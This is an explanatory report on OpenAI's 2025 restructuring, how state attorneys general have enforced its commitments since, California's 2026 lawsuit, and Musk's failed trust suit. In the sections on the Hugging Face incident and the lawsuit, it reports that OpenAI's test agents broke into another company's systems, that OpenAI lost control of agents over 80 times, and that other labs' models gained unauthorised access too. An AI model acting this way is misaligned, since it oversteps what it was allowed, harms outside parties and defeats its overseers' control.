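Opponents of the restructuring had mixed views of the result. Not for Private Gain called it a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission. Whitmer thought it was clearly better than the December 2024 plan, harder to praise compared with the structure OpenAI already had, and bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. These opponents had spent months fighting the restructuring, so their praise is more credible than that of Delaware's Senator Chris Coons, who also welcomed the benefit to his state's standing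 in corporate governance (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

The next table, adapted from Not for Private Gain's comparison, shows why the verdict depends on the starting point.

| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
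| Charity's control | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Charity governs AGI once built | Yes | No | No |
| Charity's financial interest | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | About 26 percent, plus a warrant |

The loss of control over AGI is probably the most serious, because the mission is about AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology previously excluded AGI, which OpenAI had said the charity would govern. Those rights now include AGI and last until 2032, and OpenAI Group may also sell AGI like any other product. The Safety and Security Committee could still block a dangerous release, but the Foundation no longer has a separate right to decide who benefits from AGI.

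For a charity enforcer, the existing structure seems a fairer comparison than the December plan, which was only a proposal that OpenAI had no right to carry out. Obsolete's article argues that the law allowed a restructuring only if it would serve the mission better than the status quo. Bonta's memorandum contains no finding that it would.

OpenAI's best answer, which its lawyers gave in May, is that if the old structure was driving investors away, keeping it might have left a charity with full control of a company that no longer mattered. Whitmer was unconvinced because he had seen no evidence that the old structure had held back much investment. The two attorneys general had access to OpenAI's documents, so they were better placed to judge. If they concluded that OpenAI needed the change, publishing their reasons would have answered much of the criticism.

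Critics also doubted that the Foundation would use the powers it kept. Every member of its board except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. To remove the company's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote for their own removal. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained to CalMatters of "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

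The memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Altman is not independent because he is chief executive. Obsolete's article also questions the independence of Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who each run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the overlap was less serious because the Foundation's directors still owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce. That is true, but to enforce it an official would have to show which interest a director was serving when approving a release. *Not for Private Gain* suggested requiring the committee to record its reasons when it makes each important decision. This would take little effort and would give a later attorney general evidence to present in court.

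No judge reviewed the bargain either, as Etzioni complained. Opponents could write to the two offices but had no right to see OpenAI's evidence or answer its arguments. The opponents may still have influenced the outcome. Whitmer believes public pressure encouraged the officials to confront a rich organisation, though he acknowledges that Jennings was examining the plan before most of the campaign began. It is hard to say which of the 20 commitments, if any, OpenAI would have avoided without the letters and petitions.

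The officials were in their strongest position before the restructuring closed. OpenAI had told investors that it would happen, and tens of billions of dollars depended on it. A lawsuit by either state could have delayed it for a long time, even if the state eventually lost. Bonta was also under pressure. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed leaving California if they did not get their way, although Altman later said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if sued.

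The attorneys general lost most of that leverage once the deal closed. It would have been easier in October 2025 than it is now to obtain a definition of "safety and security", a dedicated staff for the committee and penalties for breaking the agreement.

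## What public officials have done since the 2025 agreements

When Jennings and Bonta let OpenAI restructure, they took on supervising it. Most of the promises they obtained last for years, and almost nobody else can enforce them. The first year offers some evidence of how public enforcement works after a deal closes, although both offices do much of this work in private.

### Which promises OpenAI has kept

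Two groups of critics have checked OpenAI's record against the agreements. Not For Private Gain (2026) published a detailed review in September. Its authors were Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. The *OpenAI Report Card* followed in October, probably from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups sceptical of AI. It refers to a letter its authors sent Bonta in May 2026, when the coalition was pressing him to revisit the deal.

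Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments. It rated five as compliant, eight as "presumed compliant", one as partially compliant and three as "potentially noncompliant". For the other three, it was too early or there was too little information to judge. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that outsiders have seen no sign of a breach but have no way to check. The five lawyers and campaigners who did the assessment had strong reason to look closely, but could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments.

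The table gives the position in early December 2026 on the promises that outsiders can check at least partly.

| Commitment | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | Met | Appointment of Paul Christiano in September 2026 |
| Annual public report on the mission | No sign of it | None by early September, and apparently none since |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation's oversight | Doubtful | No visible oversight staff by September |
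| Notice before major changes | No sign of a breach | No known change that required notice |
| Committee's power to delay or halt releases | Met | Two formal requests for delay |
| Safety decisions on the mission alone | Disputed | The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 |

The Foundation appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, on September 9. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests it was a publicity move, because it came soon after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI met the deadline with several weeks to spare, so the complaint about timing is weaker than the complaint that the appointment changes little. In July, OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If Christiano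 and Kolter wanted to replace the company's directors, they would need at least four of those nine to vote with them.

The annual report should be the simplest promise to keep. Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for it to cover, including what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision and how the company had told the Safety and Security Committee about earlier incidents. More than 13 months after the restructuring, there is still no sign of one. OpenAI could argue that the reporting year runs to the end of a calendar or financial year. Otherwise, either attorney general could demand the report in a short letter. Anthropic has no such agreement with an attorney general, but its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers similar ground and closes with a commentary from its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

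It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has broken its promise about staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to run grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified at Musk's trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

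*OpenAI Report Card* treats staffing the committee as the Foundation's duty under the memorandum, but OpenAI Group has the duty to supply people and resources. Because the contract governing this support is not public, only an attorney general could find out whether the company has met that duty, by asking both organisations what the Foundation had requested.

Outsiders also have little information about notices. Not For Private Gain knew of no change of control, change of mission or amendment to OpenAI Group's certificate that would have required one. The planned stock-market listing may be the first real test of the notice requirements, since it could alter the rights attached to the company's shares. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over the company's board and the committee's contractual rights will remain in place after a listing.

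The accusation in *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission as part of the restructuring is weaker than it looks. The evidence is a tax form for 2024, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the form's mission statement lacked the word "safely", which had appeared in every earlier filing. But a description on a tax form does not amend a charity's legal purpose, and the new wording matches the purpose in OpenAI's founding documents. Not For Private Gain judged that the promise to leave the mission unchanged had been kept.

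### Whether safety decisions served the mission

In July 2026, experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

The incident bears on the rule that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The coalition Not For Private Gain thinks OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the incident. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity in late June and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The coalition therefore rated this commitment "potentially noncompliant".

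That rating seems about right, because a bad safety decision does not prove a breach. People who think only about the mission can still misjudge a risk. In addition, the rule binds directors, but employees probably made many of the decisions before the incident. An official enforcing the rule would have to find out which decisions reached the board and whether the directors had weighed what delay would cost shareholders.

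Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. Kolter had testified in May that the committee had formally requested two release delays and met no resistance, so it does use its powers. But the power to stop a release helps little when a model causes harm before its release. The committee is also supposed to oversee how OpenAI develops models, and the incident puts that part of its work in doubt.

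In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without enough safeguards. The group said this broke OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, and thereby broke SB 53, a California AI safety law. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cyber risk with an ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

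In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework covers models OpenAI uses internally, while the newer document mostly covers models it has deployed to outsiders. Only a breach of the newer document would expose OpenAI to penalties under SB 53, so that law may be of little use after an incident during internal testing.

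OpenAI responded to the incident in August by announcing new safeguards and an update to the Preparedness Framework, and said it would slow the training of its models in the meantime. Not For Private Gain gave it some credit for this, but objected that OpenAI was supposed to write such safeguards before it needed them. The agreements gave neither attorney general an express right to insist that it do so.

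### Subpoenas and investigations

OpenAI faced official scrutiny well before the Hugging Face incident. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users, their data and children. The same month, Florida's Attorney General sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common-law claims. By mid-November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm they attributed to ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

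The incident gave state officials a new subject to look into. On August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a coalition of 15 states demanded more information from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states thought OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, among others, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama's subpoena is also part of a consumer-protection investigation.

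Federal officials took a similar approach. *OpenAI Report Card* records that on October 14 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Anthropic is neither a charity nor controlled by one, so the inquiry does not depend on OpenAI's charitable status. That status is a slight obstacle, because the FTC's general powers do not usually extend to genuine charities. The agency can use those powers more easily against OpenAI Group than against the Foundation.

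California opened its own investigation in September. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also said he was watching whether the wider industry obeyed laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights. On September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes as an attempt to compel more detail about the security of its models and the risks they pose.

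Bonta needed a subpoena even though the 2025 memorandum entitled his office to regular meetings with OpenAI's leadership. Executives can attend a meeting without handing over the records an investigator needs.

Delaware's subpoena became public on November 2, when *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported it. Jennings has clearer authority over the Foundation's directors than any other official. One of her three priorities in reviewing the restructuring was that OpenAI's "public safety mission has primacy" (Delaware News, 2025). Her office's investigation could become the first real test of the 2025 safety commitments if it is examining what the committee knew and when. An investigation limited to the company's computer security would be much like the other states' inquiries.

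Campaigners had asked Bonta to look at a more traditional charity problem, possible conflicts of interest. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that EyesOnOpenAI urged him in May 2026 to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras Systems. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion, dates it to about two months after the memorandum, and reports that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras.

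A personal stake in a supplier does not by itself make a contract improper, but attorneys general have always asked questions about charities such as whether insiders profit from an organisation the charity controls. The Economic Security Project, whose California branch belongs to the coalition, also wanted Bonta to assess whether the Foundation was keeping its promises under the memorandum and providing independent oversight. Ten other attorneys general took their concerns about Altman's business dealings to the federal securities regulator, whose main job is to protect investors.

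### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, less than 13 months after he signed the memorandum. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to 100 people or companies that the state has not yet identified.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta calls the Hugging Face incident the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. He also says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

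The caption cites two legal grounds, neither specific to charities. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public. The state's nuisance law lets officials act against something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The complaint's opening paragraphs say that AI developers must act safely "like any business", and do not mention OpenAI's charitable purpose or the memorandum. Charity law could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of most other laws as an unlawful business practice.

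According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state wants four remedies:

- an injunction, which would order OpenAI to change its practices
- disgorgement, which would make it give up profits from the conduct in question
- abatement, which would require it to remove the danger to the public
- civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation

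The size of the penalties depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each person OpenAI had misled, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. The injunction probably matters more, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models and a judge could punish disobedience as contempt.

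Bonta is particularly critical of how OpenAI responded to his subpoenas. In the complaint, he says the company "thwarted" his investigation and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. He received what he calls "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In a later passage quoted by Headwaters Wire, he says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena.

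OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. He also complained that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

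He has a point about the other laboratories. Not For Private Gain noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it said OpenAI's incident was probably the most serious. But competitors having a similar problem does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards, or explain why Bonta's office received so little. A judge may eventually have to decide whether the company was withholding evidence or protecting sensitive security information.

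OpenAI has also invited more outside scrutiny. It wrote to California's governor in favour of stronger rules, including independent audits. On the day Bonta sued, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. These assessments could produce better technical evidence than a lawyer's subpoena, but they are voluntary, whereas a court order would bind OpenAI even if it no longer wanted the scrutiny.

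The filing of the complaint is the latest known step in court. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond to a complaint after receiving it, so OpenAI's answer was not due before mid-December. On November 22 Bonta defended the lawsuit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

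### Why Bonta may have preferred consumer law

Bonta had a signed safety agreement with OpenAI and had reserved his right to bring an ordinary charity case. He still relied first on other laws, which suggests that charity powers are awkward to use for policing an AI developer's daily conduct.

Bonta would have to prove less under consumer law, which also provides for penalties, unlike the memorandum. He can show that OpenAI misled people by comparing what it said about its safeguards with what it did. To establish that the Foundation's directors failed in their duties, he would have to prove what they knew and overcome the deference that courts give to a board's decisions. He would also have to explain what "safety and security" means, which the agreement does not define. OpenAI could reply that Bonta had accepted the structure he now claimed had failed. Nuisance law also protects the public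 at large, so Hugging Face and its users do not need to be beneficiaries of OpenAI's mission. It is a less certain route than consumer law, however, because it developed around problems such as pollution and blocked roads, and a court might hesitate to apply it to software testing.

The California complaint names the Foundation as a defendant, but that does not by itself make it a charity case. Florida also named the Foundation, in a case based on trade-practices law. The California complaint's first paragraph groups the Foundation and OpenAI Group together as "OpenAI", and most of the allegations that follow are about the two together. This is convenient for a consumer claim, but a charity claim would need to separate them, because its central question would be whether the Foundation had failed to supervise OpenAI Group.

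Suing the Foundation for penalties also puts Bonta in an odd position. His office has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets in California, yet any penalties the Foundation paid would move money meant for its mission into public funds. Disgorgement of the company's profits would also cost the Foundation money, because it owns shares in the company. These losses could be worth accepting if the case made OpenAI safer. A charity case could avoid them through other remedies, such as permanent staff for the committee, a written record of its decisions or the removal of directors who had neglected their duties.

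Another weakness of consumer law is that punishing OpenAI mainly for breaking its public promises would give it a reason to make fewer of them or word them more vaguely. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has already done something like this with the Frontier Governance Framework. The duty of a charity's directors to its mission is harder to narrow, because it does not depend on what the company publishes about its safeguards.

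Charity powers had the most effect in 2025, when OpenAI needed two officials not to object to a transaction, and they produced the committee's current legal position and Christiano's seat. They may work better for setting conditions on large changes than for correcting day-to-day failures. Bonta may also be keeping a charity claim in reserve until he has more documents. California's charity-supervision statute lets him demand records to check whether a charity is carrying out its purpose, and OpenAI accepted in the memorandum that this statute applies to the Foundation.

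The first year supports the public-enforcer view in one important respect, because officials stayed interested in OpenAI after they had their agreements. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and few donors or former directors could have investigated and filed so broad a case in that time. But he did not need special authority over charities to use the laws in the caption, and he could have used them against a company with no charitable purpose. Giving directors or donors more power to enforce OpenAI's mission would not have stopped him from using those laws.

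There is less on record about the mission. It is still unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the warning signs, whether anyone weighed revenue against safety, and whether the Cerebras contract was fair to the charity. Bonta and Jennings may be pursuing these questions confidentially. If they are not, no one outside OpenAI has a clear right to ask a court to examine them.

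## What Musk's suit against OpenAI achieved and why it failed

Elon Musk's lawsuit is the main attempt by a private litigant to have a court decide whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose. He first sued in February 2024 and withdrew the case that June without explanation (Meyer, 2025, *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*). He sued again on August 5, 2024, in federal court in Oakland, California. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

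The case depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether a donor could enforce it and whether he had sued in time. If he had won on all three points and proved a breach, Gonzalez Rogers would have decided the remedy.

### Whether Musk's gifts created a trust

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). $12.7 million of this paid for office space, and most of the rest came in quarterly instalments of $5 million. He and OpenAI never signed a document setting out the terms.

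Under the trust law that Gonzalez Rogers applied, a donor who gives money for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but one who gives it for a specific purpose may. Musk said he had attached two conditions. OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit, and it had to be open source, meaning that it would publish its technology for others to use. He relied mainly on old emails:

- In June 2015 Altman proposed setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all."
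- In September 2017, while the founders were discussing for-profit structures, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

In November 2024 Musk asked for an injunction to stop the planned restructuring until trial, which required him to show that he would probably win. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on March 4, 2025, in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She found the emails "highly suggestive", but OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit company himself, and she called his chances "a toss-up". She added that preventing a breach would be in the public interest if a trust did exist, and she offered an early trial that autumn. The trial began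 in April 2026.

Gonzalez Rogers considered it a toss-up whether there was any trust for Musk to enforce. She had accepted his standing in a footnote, but Meyer treated the toss-up as a question about standing.

OpenAI tried again to end the claim before trial. It argued that Musk had only supported its general purposes, since he wanted a nonprofit, open-source organisation to remain one. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026, comparing his gifts to a donation "to support medical research" at a hospital, which can create a trust even though the hospital does such research anyway. Her reasoning would help other donors to AI charities, because donors usually want a charity to do what it has already promised.

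Musk's evidence for the nonprofit condition looks stronger than his evidence for the open-source one. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which allows considerable secrecy. But his clearest statement of the nonprofit condition, the September 2017 email, came after he had given most of the money. He gave just under $10 million after resigning from the board in February 2018, so a trust based on that email might cover only about a quarter of his gifts.

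Musk would also have had to prove a breach. The charity still exists and appoints OpenAI Group's board, so OpenAI could argue that it had kept any promise to remain a nonprofit. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The comparison has some merit, because an OpenAI representative testified that after creating its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the charity. But the comparison leaves out the stake in the business that the charity received.

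### Whether a donor could sue

California's courts adopted the 1959 *Restatement* of trust law in *Holt*. OpenAI argued that they had never adopted the rule in the 2012 version that lets settlors sue. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California's courts regularly rely on the newer version, and she also cited *L.B. Research*, the case about the UCLA professorship.

She applied California law to these claims, including section 5142, without discussing whether that section covers a charity incorporated in Delaware. This helped Musk a great deal, because under *Wier* a Delaware judge would probably have dismissed his claim at the start.

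OpenAI also argued that Musk had lost any right to sue by giving through intermediaries. He first gave through YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up ownership of the money, and can only recommend which charities should receive it. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to let a donor sue over the fees that one of these funds charged.

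Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's position differed from Pinkert's. Pinkert had sued the fund itself and had never had a say over its fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that received his money, which the funds had sent there on his advice. A contrary rule, she wrote in January 2026, "would significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". Donors who use such funds can now cite her ruling, but California's courts do not have to follow a federal trial judge's reading of state law.

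Musk's standing as a donor covered only claims about his own gifts. He and Shivon Zilis also tried to sue on OpenAI's behalf over self-dealing, as section 5233 allows a member of the charity to do. By his own account Musk had been a member until 2018 and Zilis until 2023, but Gonzalez Rogers held in March 2025 that past membership was not enough. She dismissed the claim without considering whether any director had profited improperly, a question that arguably matters more to the public than what OpenAI promised Musk.

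Section 5233 also lets relators sue, but Musk could not get California's permission to become one. He had listed Attorney General Rob Bonta as a defendant because Bonta had not responded to Musk's attempts to add him as a plaintiff. According to Tong, Bonta's office said in April 2025 that it did not see how the lawsuit served the public interest, and it also suspected Musk's motives. Musk had led a bid for OpenAI that February. His lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. The refusal did not affect Musk's claim as a donor.

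### Whether Musk sued in time

A limitation period protects people from defending old decisions indefinitely. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, his claim that OpenAI had unfairly kept the benefit of his gifts. He sued on August 5, 2024, so the trust claim was too late if its three years had begun before August 5, 2021.

The table shows when the three years would have ended on several possible starting dates.

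| Possible start | What happened | End of the three years |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk accused his co-founders of using him to fund a startup | September 2020 |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary | March 2022 |
| September 2020 | Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" | September 2023 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion | January 2026 |

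Only the last date would have made the trust claim timely. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually without telling him how far the change went, and that the breach was not complete, or that he at least did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. Altman sent him draft terms for the subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, but wrote in the message with the announcement that investors "should never expect a profit". There is no evidence that Altman told him how high the cap on profits was or how much the charity had transferred. According to OpenAI's testimony, investors could receive more than $250 billion before the charity shared in the remaining profits.

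OpenAI answered that the subsidiary had been public knowledge since 2019. When the press reported on it, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to decide before trial whether Musk had sued too late, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she declined to split the trial and left that question to the jury. She gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each to present their cases and gave eight hours to Microsoft, which Musk accused of helping OpenAI breach the trust. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that both claims against OpenAI were too late. It found for Microsoft on the same ground.

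The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted its finding immediately. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

The finding seems right. Musk may not have known in 2019 how much the charity had given up, but by September 2020 he believed that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. He then had almost three years to investigate and sue. He hired lawyers to look into his claims in 2023 but did not file his first case until February 2024.

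The jurors decided only whether Musk had sued in time, as the verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt therefore overstated the verdict when he told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". Musk was also unfair to call the verdict a "calendar technicality". Limitation periods exist partly to protect people who rely on arrangements that nobody has challenged, and investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI after 2019.

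Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That is the latest known step in the case. The notice of appeal that his company xAI filed in July 2026 concerns a separate trade-secret lawsuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His own appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Even if he won, he would probably need another trial before anyone ruled on the mission. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, Ghosh, a law professor, doubted that a court would ever reach that issue.

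### How long an attorney general has

Government Code section 12596 appears to give California's attorney general ten years after a claim arises to enforce a charitable trust or recover a charity's property, far longer than a private litigant has. The next table compares the deadlines for OpenAI's two restructurings, assuming that each period began when OpenAI announced the change.

| Claim | 2019 restructuring | 2025 restructuring |
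|---|---|---|
| Donor's claim for unjust enrichment (two years) | March 2021 | October 2027 |
| Donor's claim for breach of charitable trust (three years) | March 2022 | October 2028 |
| Attorney general's claim (ten years) | March 2029 | October 2035 |

On these assumptions, the attorney general can still sue over the 2019 restructuring, although the deadline for a donor to sue passed more than four years ago. He might not win. OpenAI says the charity received a fairly valued stake for its assets in 2019. Bonta also agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, so he would have trouble challenging it unless OpenAI had misled him or broken its commitments. And a judge is less likely to undo a transaction as more investors and employees depend on it.

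Short limitation periods are a particular problem when a charity drifts from its purpose in small steps. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the charity still controlled the business and that investors' returns were capped. A donor who waited for clearer evidence risked suing too late. Donors are therefore safest suing at the first sign of change, which encourages the premature lawsuits that opponents of private enforcement worry about.

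A legislature could give donors more time to sue, or start the limitation period only when a charity discloses the full terms of a restructuring. Either change would leave investors uncertain for longer. The second seems more reasonable, because OpenAI could have started the period in 2019 by publishing the size of the profit cap and a list of the assets it had moved.

### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up profits that he attributed to his gifts. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), he based this on four things:

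- Musk's share of OpenAI's funding before he left in 2018
- the ownership stake that the founders had proposed for him in 2017
- the stake he now holds in xAI
- his contributions other than money

Wazzan attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's gifts, about 3,500 times what Musk had given. Gonzalez Rogers allowed him to testify, but stressed that she was deciding whether his method was reliable enough for a court to hear, not whether she agreed with it.

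The calculation treats Musk as an early investor who deserves a share of the company. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that he gave the money to a charity, especially since he could take a tax deduction when he paid it into the donor-advised funds. A donor who can collect an investor's return from a charity has a strong reason to sue even when the suit would not benefit the public.

Musk removed much of this objection in April 2026 by proposing that any money go to the charity. He also wanted a court order requiring OpenAI to keep to its founding mission and nonprofit form, according to Good Morning America (2026). These are much better remedies for a breach of charitable trust. But he had pursued the case for 20 months before proposing to redirect the money, and if OpenAI had offered to settle that winter, he would have been bargaining over a payment to himself.

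Gonzalez Rogers never ruled on any of this. She began hearing evidence on remedies while the jury was deliberating, and Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict.

### What the suit produced

Although Musk lost, his lawsuit made public a good deal of evidence about OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers required the lawyers to publish each day's exhibits by 3 p.m. From May 4 the public could also listen to the trial live, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). By contrast, the two attorneys general kept most of their review of the restructuring confidential.

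Some of the most revealing evidence came from the private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, he wrote that saying so would be "a lie" if they became a for-profit company three months later, and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The notes do not prove a breach of trust, and OpenAI did remain a nonprofit for the time being. But outsiders can almost never obtain such evidence about motives without a court's help.

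Microsoft's emails were also useful. In March 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about Altman's commercial plans. Other documents show that in February 2022 Altman gave Microsoft a restructuring plan that would end the charity's formal control. OpenAI did not publish such a plan until December 2024.

The trial also gave the public its best view of the Safety and Security Committee. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter described the committee's two formal requests for delay and testified that its questions or requests for data had held up a model on many other occasions. Campaigners have since used this testimony to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises to the attorneys general. If Gonzalez Rogers had first held a separate trial on the limitation question, Kolter would probably never have testified.

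The evidence was limited to what Musk needed for his claims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell could testify for him about the risks of AI and the pressure on companies to pursue it, but had offered no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses mention their negotiations with the attorneys general, but not the officials' decisions. She reasoned that neither office had sent anyone whom Musk's lawyers could question. The trial therefore revealed little about whether the 2025 restructuring was fair to the charity.

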